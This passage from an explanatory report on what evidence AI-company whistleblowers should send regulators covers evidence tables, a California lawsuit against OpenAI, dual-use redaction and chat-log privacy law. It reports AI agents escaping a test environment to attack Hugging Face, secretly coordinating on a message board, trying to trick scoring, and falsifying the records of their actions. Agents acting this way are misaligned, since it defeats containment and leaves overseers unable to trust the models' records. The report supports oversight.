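Most of the practical lessons also apply to a company. An employee should read what they send, leave out sensitive parts that the allegation does not need, and assume that a recipient may copy the material against the employee's wishes. The employee in the invented case is reporting one false statement about one failed evaluation, so they have no pattern to prove. If the company had failed a dozen evaluations and announced only the ones it passed, the employee could show the pattern with a dated table of every result, without sending a dozen sets of transcripts.

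The harsh criminal law on national security leaks mostly does not apply to company files. A company's "confidential" label does not make a file national defence information, and American courts have generally limited the Espionage Act to information that the government itself keeps closely held. An employee who reports a trade secret to an official in confidence also has the federal immunity, which has no equivalent in the Espionage Act.

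Working for a private employer does not in itself protect someone who leaks classified material. Ellsberg, Snowden and Winner all worked for private organizations when they copied their documents. If an AI company and a government agency jointly test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, some of the prompts and results may be classified. An employee who took a classified page home, or sent it to an ordinary regulator's tip line, could be prosecuted under the same law as Winner. Before copying anything, they would need to find an official authorized to receive it.

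## Which AI artifacts does a safety regulator need?

Most of an AI company's files are not classified, so an employee with a safety concern can usually go to an ordinary regulator. They still have to decide which AI artifacts to send. The artifacts that would do the most damage if misused are often poor evidence of what a company did. For example, model weights don't show who knew about a failed test, but a two-line message might.

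### From testimony to model weights

Evidence about an AI company runs roughly in this order, from least to most sensitive:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testimony** | What a person saw, heard or did, including decisions nobody wrote down | Exact scores or wording, if the company disputes them | The witness's anonymity, and any secrets in the account |
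| **Pointer** (what evidence exists and where) | Little alone, though accurate details suggest inside knowledge | The contents of the records | Someone at the company could learn which records to delete |
| **Dated messages and decision records** | Who knew what, and when | Whether their beliefs were correct | Private details, legal advice and sometimes a valuable technique |
| **Evaluation summaries** | The company's own result for a particular model and date | Whether the test was sound | Rivals and attackers learn what the model can do |
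| **Selected transcripts or logs** | What the model did on particular occasions | How often it does this | Dangerous instructions, users' data and company methods |
| **Evaluation code and prompts** | How the test and its scoring work | Whether the company used this version for the disputed result | A spoiled test, and tools for building stronger agents |
| **Supervised model access** | How the model behaves now | How an earlier version behaved, or what managers knew | Outsiders could use the model until someone revokes the stolen login |
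| **Model weights** | How the model behaves under any test, including tests that modify it | What managers knew, or what happened in a past incident | Permanent loss of control over the model |

The order is only a rough guide, because one message can be more sensitive than a whole transcript. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts the company data it holds into four categories. Published data is the least sensitive, then unpublished results from public models, then results and outputs from private models. The most sensitive category includes information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. An email about an unreported incident would rank above the transcript of a failed test. METR depends on companies' willingness to share data, so its ranking probably reflects commercial harm as well as public danger.

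Transcripts are more sensitive if they include the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Companies often hide this text from users, and METR groups it with the outputs of private models.

A redacted evaluation summary can be good evidence if an independent reviewer has seen the full version. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. A regulator could ask for a similar review instead of circulating the full report among its staff.

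With supervised access, an official or outside evaluator questions a model that stays on the company's computers. The main danger is that someone steals the login. In March 2026, an attacker stole a digital key that METR used for public models and consumed credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR could replace the key, which nobody can do with leaked weights. But in three weeks, someone with a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do far more harm than a financial loss.

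### Matching the evidence to the allegation

An agency needs much less to open an inquiry than to prove its case. These starting points are not official rules, but they are consistent with how the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treat tips:

| Allegation | Least evidence that could open an inquiry | Further evidence needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **False safety statement** | The public statement, and a pointer to the internal result that contradicts it | The evaluation report, its edit history, and messages showing who knew the result |
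| **Skipped evaluation** | The company's commitment to run the test, and testimony that nobody ran it | Test schedules, computing records, the release decision and interviews with testers |
| **Unreported incident** | The date, what happened, and who noticed or suffered from it | Incident records, system logs, and messages about whether to report it |
| **Weak security** | A description of the missing protection and what it exposes | Access logs, earlier warnings, and a test by authorized inspectors |
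| **Unreported dangerous model behavior** | A dated account of the behavior, the model version, and where the transcript is stored | Transcripts from a known sample, supervised tests of the model, and records of what staff concluded |

A skipped evaluation is the easiest of these to report without taking files, because there is no report to copy. The agency can ask the company for the results, and if the company produces none, that is evidence the test was not run. The employee helps most by ruling out innocent explanations, such as that an outside contractor ran the test or that the team gave it another name.

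If an incident went unreported, the agency also has to establish that a law such as SB 53 required a report. The employee should name the affected organization if they can, because it may have its own logs.

Weak security is harder to prove from documents, since a policy can describe a protection that doesn't work. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR announced in October 2026. An agency could commission a similar test, but an employee who tried one without permission could be disciplined, as Evans was at Bolton School.

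An allegation of dangerous model behavior is the most likely to require access to the model itself. A transcript can show that the model once gave dangerous advice, but a company may reply that the prompt was unrealistic or that it has since fixed the problem. Someone then has to test the model again.

### The evidence behind California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials began to act on public information. On 4 August, a coalition of states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cited press coverage for its facts, including a Reuters story in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week. According to Forkast, the states also warned OpenAI in the letter that it could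 face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of people's losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, opens with allegations that rest on:

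- OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments;
- OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- its admission to the office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing;
- similar attacks that OpenAI and others identified afterwards, including one on OpenAI's own systems;
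- a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI;
- OpenAI's limited answers to the state's subpoenas.

None of these allegations depends on evaluation code or model weights. Most of the evidence is public statements and what the company told officials. The complaint's introduction also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but does not identify the evidence. An insider could have helped most with that allegation, by pointing to the policy and to a dated decision to ignore it.

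California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI made false safety statements and had weak security. The public record was enough to start an inquiry into both, but the lawsuit is a much less useful guide to what would prove the allegations, because the court has not yet decided whether they are true. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. To win, California may need system logs and internal messages about the company's monitoring.

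This case was also easier to discover than most because the agents attacked another company. A dangerous evaluation result normally harms nobody outside the developer at first, so a regulator may need an insider even to learn that it exists.

The subpoena dispute shows a weakness in relying on pointers, which are useful only if the agency can get the records. California says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company provided only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the office.

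An employee could have made such an answer harder to defend by giving the state the dates and reference numbers of the incidents. The office could then have demanded each record by number and told a judge which ones were missing. The list would still be sensitive, but it would be a few pages long and contain no code.

### What 1,300 transcripts added

The state's allegations concern OpenAI's conduct, but explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face required much more detailed evidence. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings and worked with METR and Redwood to study the agents' behavior, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

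METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside researchers' access. Three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

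They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI initially said that its models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. From the records, METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. An evaluation summary would probably not have revealed this.

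The choice of transcripts mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR said the additional visits and data substantially deepened its understanding.

An employee who selects ten alarming transcripts can show that a model did something ten times, but not whether that was in a hundred runs or a million. It would help the regulator to know how the employee found the ten transcripts and how many others they checked. The employee can explain this in two sentences, which would reveal almost nothing about the model.

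Transcripts can also be wrong. In at least 96 of those METR examined, or about 7 percent, agents had deliberately made the record of their actions inaccurate. METR saw only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but it could not rule out subtler ones, or that agents had altered or deleted some of the messages. A regulator may therefore need to check a transcript against separate system logs before treating it as proof, especially if the model could have interfered with the record.

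METR's researchers also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose. A state agency that received 1,300 transcripts from a whistleblower would face the same problem, probably with fewer experts and less time from the company's staff.

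METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how training had produced the behavior, mostly because these questions were outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI did report some evidence about training. In some cases its models had received rewards after using methods the company had not intended, which can reinforce such behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To check this explanation, a regulator would need training records, which METR ranks among the most sensitive data.

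OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR said that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Its researchers seem to have been careful, but they could examine only what OpenAI agreed to provide. A government investigator should have the power to demand the rest.

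### Claims that require access to the model

Some researchers who study AI audits would object that documents are never enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, the ability to give the trained model inputs and see its outputs. This provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, whereas a company's report might describe a badly designed test or an older version of the model. The auditor can also try new questions and repeat them as often as necessary.

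Even that may be too little, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings or modify it. For example, if a company had trained a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, black-box tests might show only refusals. A small amount of further training could reveal that the model still had the dangerous knowledge and that someone who stole the model could easily recover it.

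These objections are convincing for claims about what a model can do or how it would behave in new circumstances. METR could not query the main model in the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and cut off even its own researchers' access. Transcripts show what the agents did that week, but they can't show whether the agents would have caused more serious harm if given a different task. The Decoder reports that METR, on 28 July, the day before it agreed on the investigation with OpenAI, called for independent investigations of serious incidents, for which researchers would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff.

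The objections are much weaker for claims about what a company knew, said or failed to do. Even when a regulator needs access to the model, that does not give an employee a good reason to copy the weights. The July attack involved many agents with access to shared software, and a copy of the weights would not have reproduced those conditions. The agency would also need suitable hardware and very good security. Even METR, which handles confidential AI data, accidentally put some outputs from private models in a database that outsiders could have reached through a software bug. METR believes nobody exploited the bug, but a similar mistake with weights could be irreversible.

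Supervised access avoids most of this risk, though an agency needs skilled people to use it. California's SB 53 relies on companies to disclose evidence about their risks and gives government bodies the power to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) says that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, officials may have to bring in outside evaluators. An employee can help by identifying the exact version of the model, so that the agency can order the company to preserve it along with the documents.

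The employee in the invented case alleges a false safety statement, so a copy of the announcement and a note of where to find the evaluation report should be enough to open an inquiry. The report and the internal messages would then be the most important evidence. If the company replied that the test was faulty, investigators could inspect the transcripts and scoring code on its premises and have an expert repeat the test under supervision. But the company may have changed the model since the announcement, so a pass now would not show that the announcement was true when it was made.

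## How can a report prove a hazard without passing on the hazardous details?

The most convincing evidence that a model failed a biological-weapons test may be a transcript that contains its instructions for making the weapon. Biologists call such material dual-use, meaning that people could use it for good or for harm. This definition comes from *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) by the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government. Because so much biology fits the definition, the board reserves special scrutiny for "dual use research of concern", whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment.

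One way to handle dual-use evidence is to divide a report into four layers and decide separately who should receive each.

| Layer | Failed biological evaluation | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model scored above the company's safety limit | Strangers can take over a computer that runs the program |
| **Evidence that it is true** | The scores, experts' scores for comparison, and a reviewer's confirmation | The program's maker has reproduced the problem |
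| **Method that produced the evidence** | The number and type of questions, the grading, and which safeguards were on | The kind of testing that exposed the flaw |
| **Details that enable harm** | The questions, the model's answers, and prompts that defeat its safeguards | The exact location of the flaw, and working attack code |

The boundaries between the layers aren't perfect. Even the claim can help an attacker, because people who read a public statement that a particular model gives good advice on weapons will know which model to try. But the first three layers contain most of what a regulator needs to open a case.

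### How software researchers divide a report

Security researchers usually report software flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher first explains privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the program) how to reproduce the flaw. The explanation often includes working attack code, because the vendor has to find the flaw and check that its repair works.

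If the vendor does not answer, or many vendors share the flaw, the finder can turn to an authority such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The authority contacts the vendors and helps them release their fixes at the same time. It needs to know how serious the flaw is and whom it affects, but often does not need the attack code.

The public normally hears about the flaw when the repair is ready. A typical notice gives the affected versions, a severity rating and instructions for updating. Technical details may follow. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. The 90-day deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

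An AI whistleblower can't follow this order. In the invented case, the company already knows about the failed test and has lied about it, so the whistleblower has to tell the authority first. The details also stay dangerous for longer, because no update makes instructions for a biological weapon harmless, whereas attack code loses most of its usefulness once users have updated their software.

### The bird flu papers

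In 2011, two research groups with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

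Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals. NSABB wanted to warn governments that it could, so in late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the methods and data that would let a reader recreate the viruses. It had never made such a recommendation before.

According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider redacting the papers only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full results. Some experts thought laboratories monitoring wild viruses could look for the mutations described in the papers as an early warning of a pandemic.

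In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including both lead researchers. They agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for selective sharing, as reported in CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Someone would have had to decide who qualified for access, store the information and punish leaks across many countries. Countries that supplied virus samples might also have stopped if they could not see the results. The group preferred full publication, although NSABB's chair and the head of the institute that had funded the work did not support it.

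Redaction also caused a legal problem. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls if scientists share it freely. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost that exemption when they agreed to remove details, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier considered submitting his revised paper without a Dutch export permit, but an official warned of penalties of up to six years in prison. He gave in but still disputed that he needed one, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study*.

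In March 2012, NSABB reversed its position. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said a major factor was the lack of any way to share the details selectively, which left the board with an all-or-nothing choice.

The board also had new information from Fouchier, who had clarified that his altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when it spread through the air. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable someone to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and easily transmissible. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling".

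Both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012, but even the majority had wanted to keep some information out of Fouchier's. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that the information was an extra mutation he had described to the board but left out of the paper.

The redaction plan failed largely because hundreds of people around the world might have needed the missing details. An employee reporting a false safety statement has a much easier problem, because the details may need to reach only one qualified specialist at one regulator. The regulator should find that specialist before a hazardous file arrives.

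NSABB later listed four signs that researchers may need to restrict their results: the potential harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. An employee could apply the same list to a transcript. A transcript that repeats textbook material adds little danger, but one that solves a problem skilled people had been unable to solve should stay on the company's computers until a specialist can examine it there.

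### How companies describe biological tests

AI companies already publish results from tests for dangerous abilities without publishing the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the threat a test addresses, the number of questions, the graders, the exact model version, the safeguards in use and the scores of human experts. A company should also state which scores would indicate that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. Nearly all of this is evidence or method, which a company can disclose without revealing how to make a weapon.

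The standard also asks for one sample question and answer, but lets the company black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example that hides the pathogen, the genetic change and every laboratory step. A reader can still see that the question asks for a full protocol, that about 600 words of procedure are missing from the answer, and that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test. If a company has to leave out more, it can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

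*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before the standard existed. None of the three included a sample question. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, so it is weak evidence of what companies publish now. California's SB 53 now requires summaries, but they do not have to give this level of detail about each test.

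Reed and colleagues also showed how much the format of a test's questions can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a test about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. A reader who saw only the first result could easily conclude that o3 was no more capable than o1. An employee who reports a score should therefore include the question format, which reveals nothing dangerous.

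### A warning that named no algorithm

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

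Three US agencies had already issued a warning on 2 December that mentioned discoveries by AI companies without describing them. The National Security Agency separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but refused to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

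The public therefore received the claim, official confirmation and advice on what to do, but not the method or the harmful details. This works fairly well because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which no vendor can repair. The main remedy is to replace the affected algorithms, and an organization that adopts the new standards everywhere doesn't need to know which old ones are weak. One that can replace only some of its systems this year would benefit from knowing.

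Secrecy also caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, and Whitehouse had to explain that the two were "not in the same ballpark". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings that week unsettled financial markets. Naming the algorithms would have ended some of the guessing but also told attackers where to look.

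Anthropic had been much more open in July about weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither finding affected systems in use.

Whitehouse's confirmation is good evidence but not fully independent. His agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin's article does not explain how the agency checked it. The companies' behaviour also gives some support. They moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change they would be less likely to make if they doubted the result.

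### Who checks what readers cannot see

The main objection to redaction is that it prevents independent checking. Scientists trust a result partly because others can repeat the experiment, which they cannot do if steps are missing. A company could also cite public safety to redact the details that show a test was poorly designed, and a whistleblower could exaggerate what a transcript shows if nobody else is allowed to read it.

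The usual answer, that a few qualified people can check the evidence for everyone, is mostly right, since few readers of a virology paper could repeat the experiment and the rest already rely on those who can. But the public still needs to know who the checkers were, what they saw and who chose them. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that officials had picked the board's agenda and speakers to get the decision they wanted. The National Institutes of Health replied, but outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the board had met in private.

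Qualified people can also disagree. The board's 18 voting members split over how dangerous Fouchier's details were, and NSABB later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". A reviewer in the invented case would compare a score with a published limit, which requires much less judgment than predicting how someone might misuse a virus.

Some types of hazard are also easier for others to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it works. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof could help confirm it, but an expert would still have to check that the proof addresses the right question.

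A researcher who wanted to keep the HAWK code secret could instead have someone else choose a key and a message, then forge the signature. This would show that the attack works without showing how, much like cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim. A biological test has no equally simple demonstration, because the clearest proof that a model gives dangerous instructions is the instructions themselves. A specialist has to read them and report the findings.

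### A summary of the failed evaluation

The employee in the invented case could add this summary to the tip about Norvane AI:

> In evaluation EV-0417, dated 21 April 2026, Heron 3 exceeded the limit for biological-weapons risk in Norvane's published safety policy. Norvane announced on 4 May that the model had passed. It answered 74 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over five runs, with a likely range of 66 to 82 percent given the number of questions. Norvane set the limit of 60 percent in January, before the test. Ten virologists with internet access averaged 57 percent on the same questions. The test has 120 short-answer questions about solving practical laboratory problems, and Norvane chose it to measure whether a model could give expert help to someone with basic training in biology. Two outside biologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or the model had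 written it. These results are for the model without the filters planned for release. With the filters on, it scored 22 percent. The policy applies the limit to the model without filters because users may find ways around them. This is a typical question, with the answer withheld: "An experiment with [organism withheld] failed at [step withheld]. What is the most likely cause, and how would you correct it?" I have left out all other questions, all of the model's answers, and the prompts used in the test. I have not copied them, but they are in the final report in the evaluation team's shared folder. I ask that a biosecurity specialist read them at Norvane's offices.

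The 22 percent score is in the company's favour, but the summary includes the reason it does not excuse the announcement, and investigators can check that reason against the published policy.

Writing a new summary is safer than blacking out parts of the original report, because the summary contains only the facts the employee chooses to include. An employee who isn't a biologist may not recognize every dangerous detail in a forty-page document, and badly redacted files sometimes still contain the hidden text.

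The summary is still confidential and should go only to the regulator. If the employee later had legal protection to speak publicly, the two sentences under "Claim" would be enough.

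## When may a report include AI users' personal data?

Disclosing users' conversations with a released model is rarely as dangerous as disclosing a failed biological-weapons test, but it can humiliate the users. These conversations are also often the strongest evidence that a chatbot has harmed someone, because the harm usually happens in the conversation, whereas an evaluation can only predict it.

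In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after she committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. An employee who wanted to report the leaders' decision at the time would have had to describe the contents of the chats, because the disagreement was about how serious they were.

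Logs like these also contain much that no regulator needs. Another article by Mother Jones (2026) describes the chats of a gunman at Florida State University, which showed that he had been lonely and suicidal for months. Most users have done nothing wrong, but they confide just as much. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave examples such as intimate letters to partners and questions about immigration status or personal finances. Users also describe relatives and colleagues who may never have used the product.

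### Data minimization in Europe

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. This principle, called data minimization, binds the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. Replacing a user's name with a number does not avoid the rule if someone could still trace the chat to that user.

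An AI company is normally the controller of its users' chats, and a regulator that receives copies becomes responsible for them. Poler De Zwart (2021) explains in *Whistleblower Programs and EU Data Protection Law Compliance* that the GDPR also applies to a company's own whistleblowing channel.

An employee who handles chats on the employer's instructions is not a controller under the GDPR, but one who copies them for their own purposes may become one. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities probably does not cover reporting an employer to an agency. A company could therefore accuse a whistleblower of breaking privacy law. Article 21(7) of the EU whistleblower Directive addresses this by listing "breach of data protection rules" among the claims that a whistleblower who passes the necessity test can defeat.

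Article 17 of the Directive prohibits collecting personal data that are "manifestly not relevant for the handling of a specific report" and requires anyone who collects such data by accident to delete them without undue delay. The wording is aimed at the company or authority that handles the report. The necessity test, rather than Article 17, governs what the employee may send.

Suppose an employee sends an authority ten harmful conversations along with 10,000 others from the same folder. The authority would have to delete any that were "manifestly" irrelevant to the report, so the employee would have exposed those users for no benefit. The authority could keep conversations whose relevance was doubtful. It could also keep some harmless ones if the allegation was about how often the model gave bad advice, because nobody can calculate a rate from the bad answers alone.

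Users have some protection after a report arrives. Internal channels must keep confidential the identity of any third party mentioned in a report, and third parties should include users. A court that followed *Halet* could also weigh the harm to users when deciding whether a disclosure was justified, because the judges in that case considered the interests of PwC's clients as well as PwC's own.

### Patient records in the United States

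The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The nearest equivalent to data minimization is the "minimum necessary" rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They may not disclose a whole medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it. Exceptions include disclosures to the patient and to the patient's doctors for treatment.

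HIPAA would cover an AI company that processes records for a hospital, but it generally does not cover a consumer chatbot, even if a user types in the same diagnosis.

Under a separate HIPAA provision for whistleblowers, a hospital does not violate the privacy rules when an employee discloses patient information in the good-faith belief that the hospital has acted unlawfully, breached professional standards or endangered patients, workers or the public. The employee must give the information to an agency or accreditation body with authority over the matter, or to a lawyer they have hired for advice. The provision does not limit how many records the employee may disclose.

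But this provision excuses only the hospital. HIPAA's ban on retaliation does protect people who oppose a privacy violation, if they do so reasonably and don't improperly disclose patient information. An employee who reports other wrongdoing usually has to rely on another law.

A 2014 case involved a woman named Aldrich, who worked for the chief executive of Rural Health Services Consortium, a medical provider. After a dismissed colleague sued for age discrimination, the chief executive emailed Aldrich, telling her to delete the message and warning that the colleague's lawyers might read it. Aldrich suspected her boss of destroying evidence, so she forwarded all the emails between them to her personal Yahoo account. Many contained confidential patient information. She refused to erase them, and the company fired her.

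The Sixth Circuit, which had also decided *Niswander*, rejected Aldrich's retaliation claim. According to Law360's *When Taking Health Information Is 'Protected Activity'* (2014), the court held that "indiscriminately" sending confidential documents to a personal account was not reasonable. The emails had nothing to do with the colleague's lawsuit, and she had never given them to his lawyers. The court added that the law would have protected her if she had disclosed them in response to a subpoena.

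HIPAA's whistleblower provision would not have helped her either, because she sent the records to her own inbox, which was not a permitted recipient. Yet her suspicion was reasonable, and a single email had caused it. If she had kept only that email and taken it to a lawyer, she would have had a much better case. *Quinlan* and *Saavedra* also involved other people's private records, but Quinlan had at least given the records to her own lawyers for her own claim.

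### Whether communications law covers a chatbot

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that offer certain communications and storage services to the public may disclose the contents of their users' messages. Congress wrote it long before AI chatbots were widely used, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers them.

The Act clearly applies to email. A conversation with a model is harder to classify, because the user is not writing to another person. A chatbot might instead count as a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. But the Act bans these services from disclosing contents only if the provider may not access the contents for any purpose beyond storage and processing. The ban may therefore not cover an AI company that trains its models on users' chats.

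OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret in lawsuits over the shooting. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling does not bind other judges, and another company might present better arguments.

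Corley ordered the release of most of the chats but let the parties withhold tactical advice and guidance on making explosives and other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT had responded to a user who said she was a minor was a central issue in the lawsuits. Intimate material can therefore be necessary evidence. But much of the content was already public, and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in it. A judge might well decide differently about living users who have done nothing wrong.

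If the Act did cover chatbots, an employee would have a harder choice. The Act has exceptions for a user's consent and for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but none for whistleblowers, and federal trade secret immunity would not help. The employee could argue that the ban on disclosure binds the provider and not its staff, which is plausible but risky to rely on.

Telling the regulator where to find the chats might not work either. The Act limits how government agencies can compel providers to hand over the contents of messages. Agencies often need a criminal warrant, which a civil regulator such as the SEC cannot get. An employee could still report how many users the model had harmed, since a total does not reveal the contents of any message.

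### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

The largest known test of sharing chat logs safely comes from a copyright lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles, and they wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduces them. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI then began to de-identify the sample by removing details that could reveal who had written each chat.

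In November 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample. It offered to find those with search terms. In a letter that Willison (2025) quoted, it added that courts do not let people suing Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

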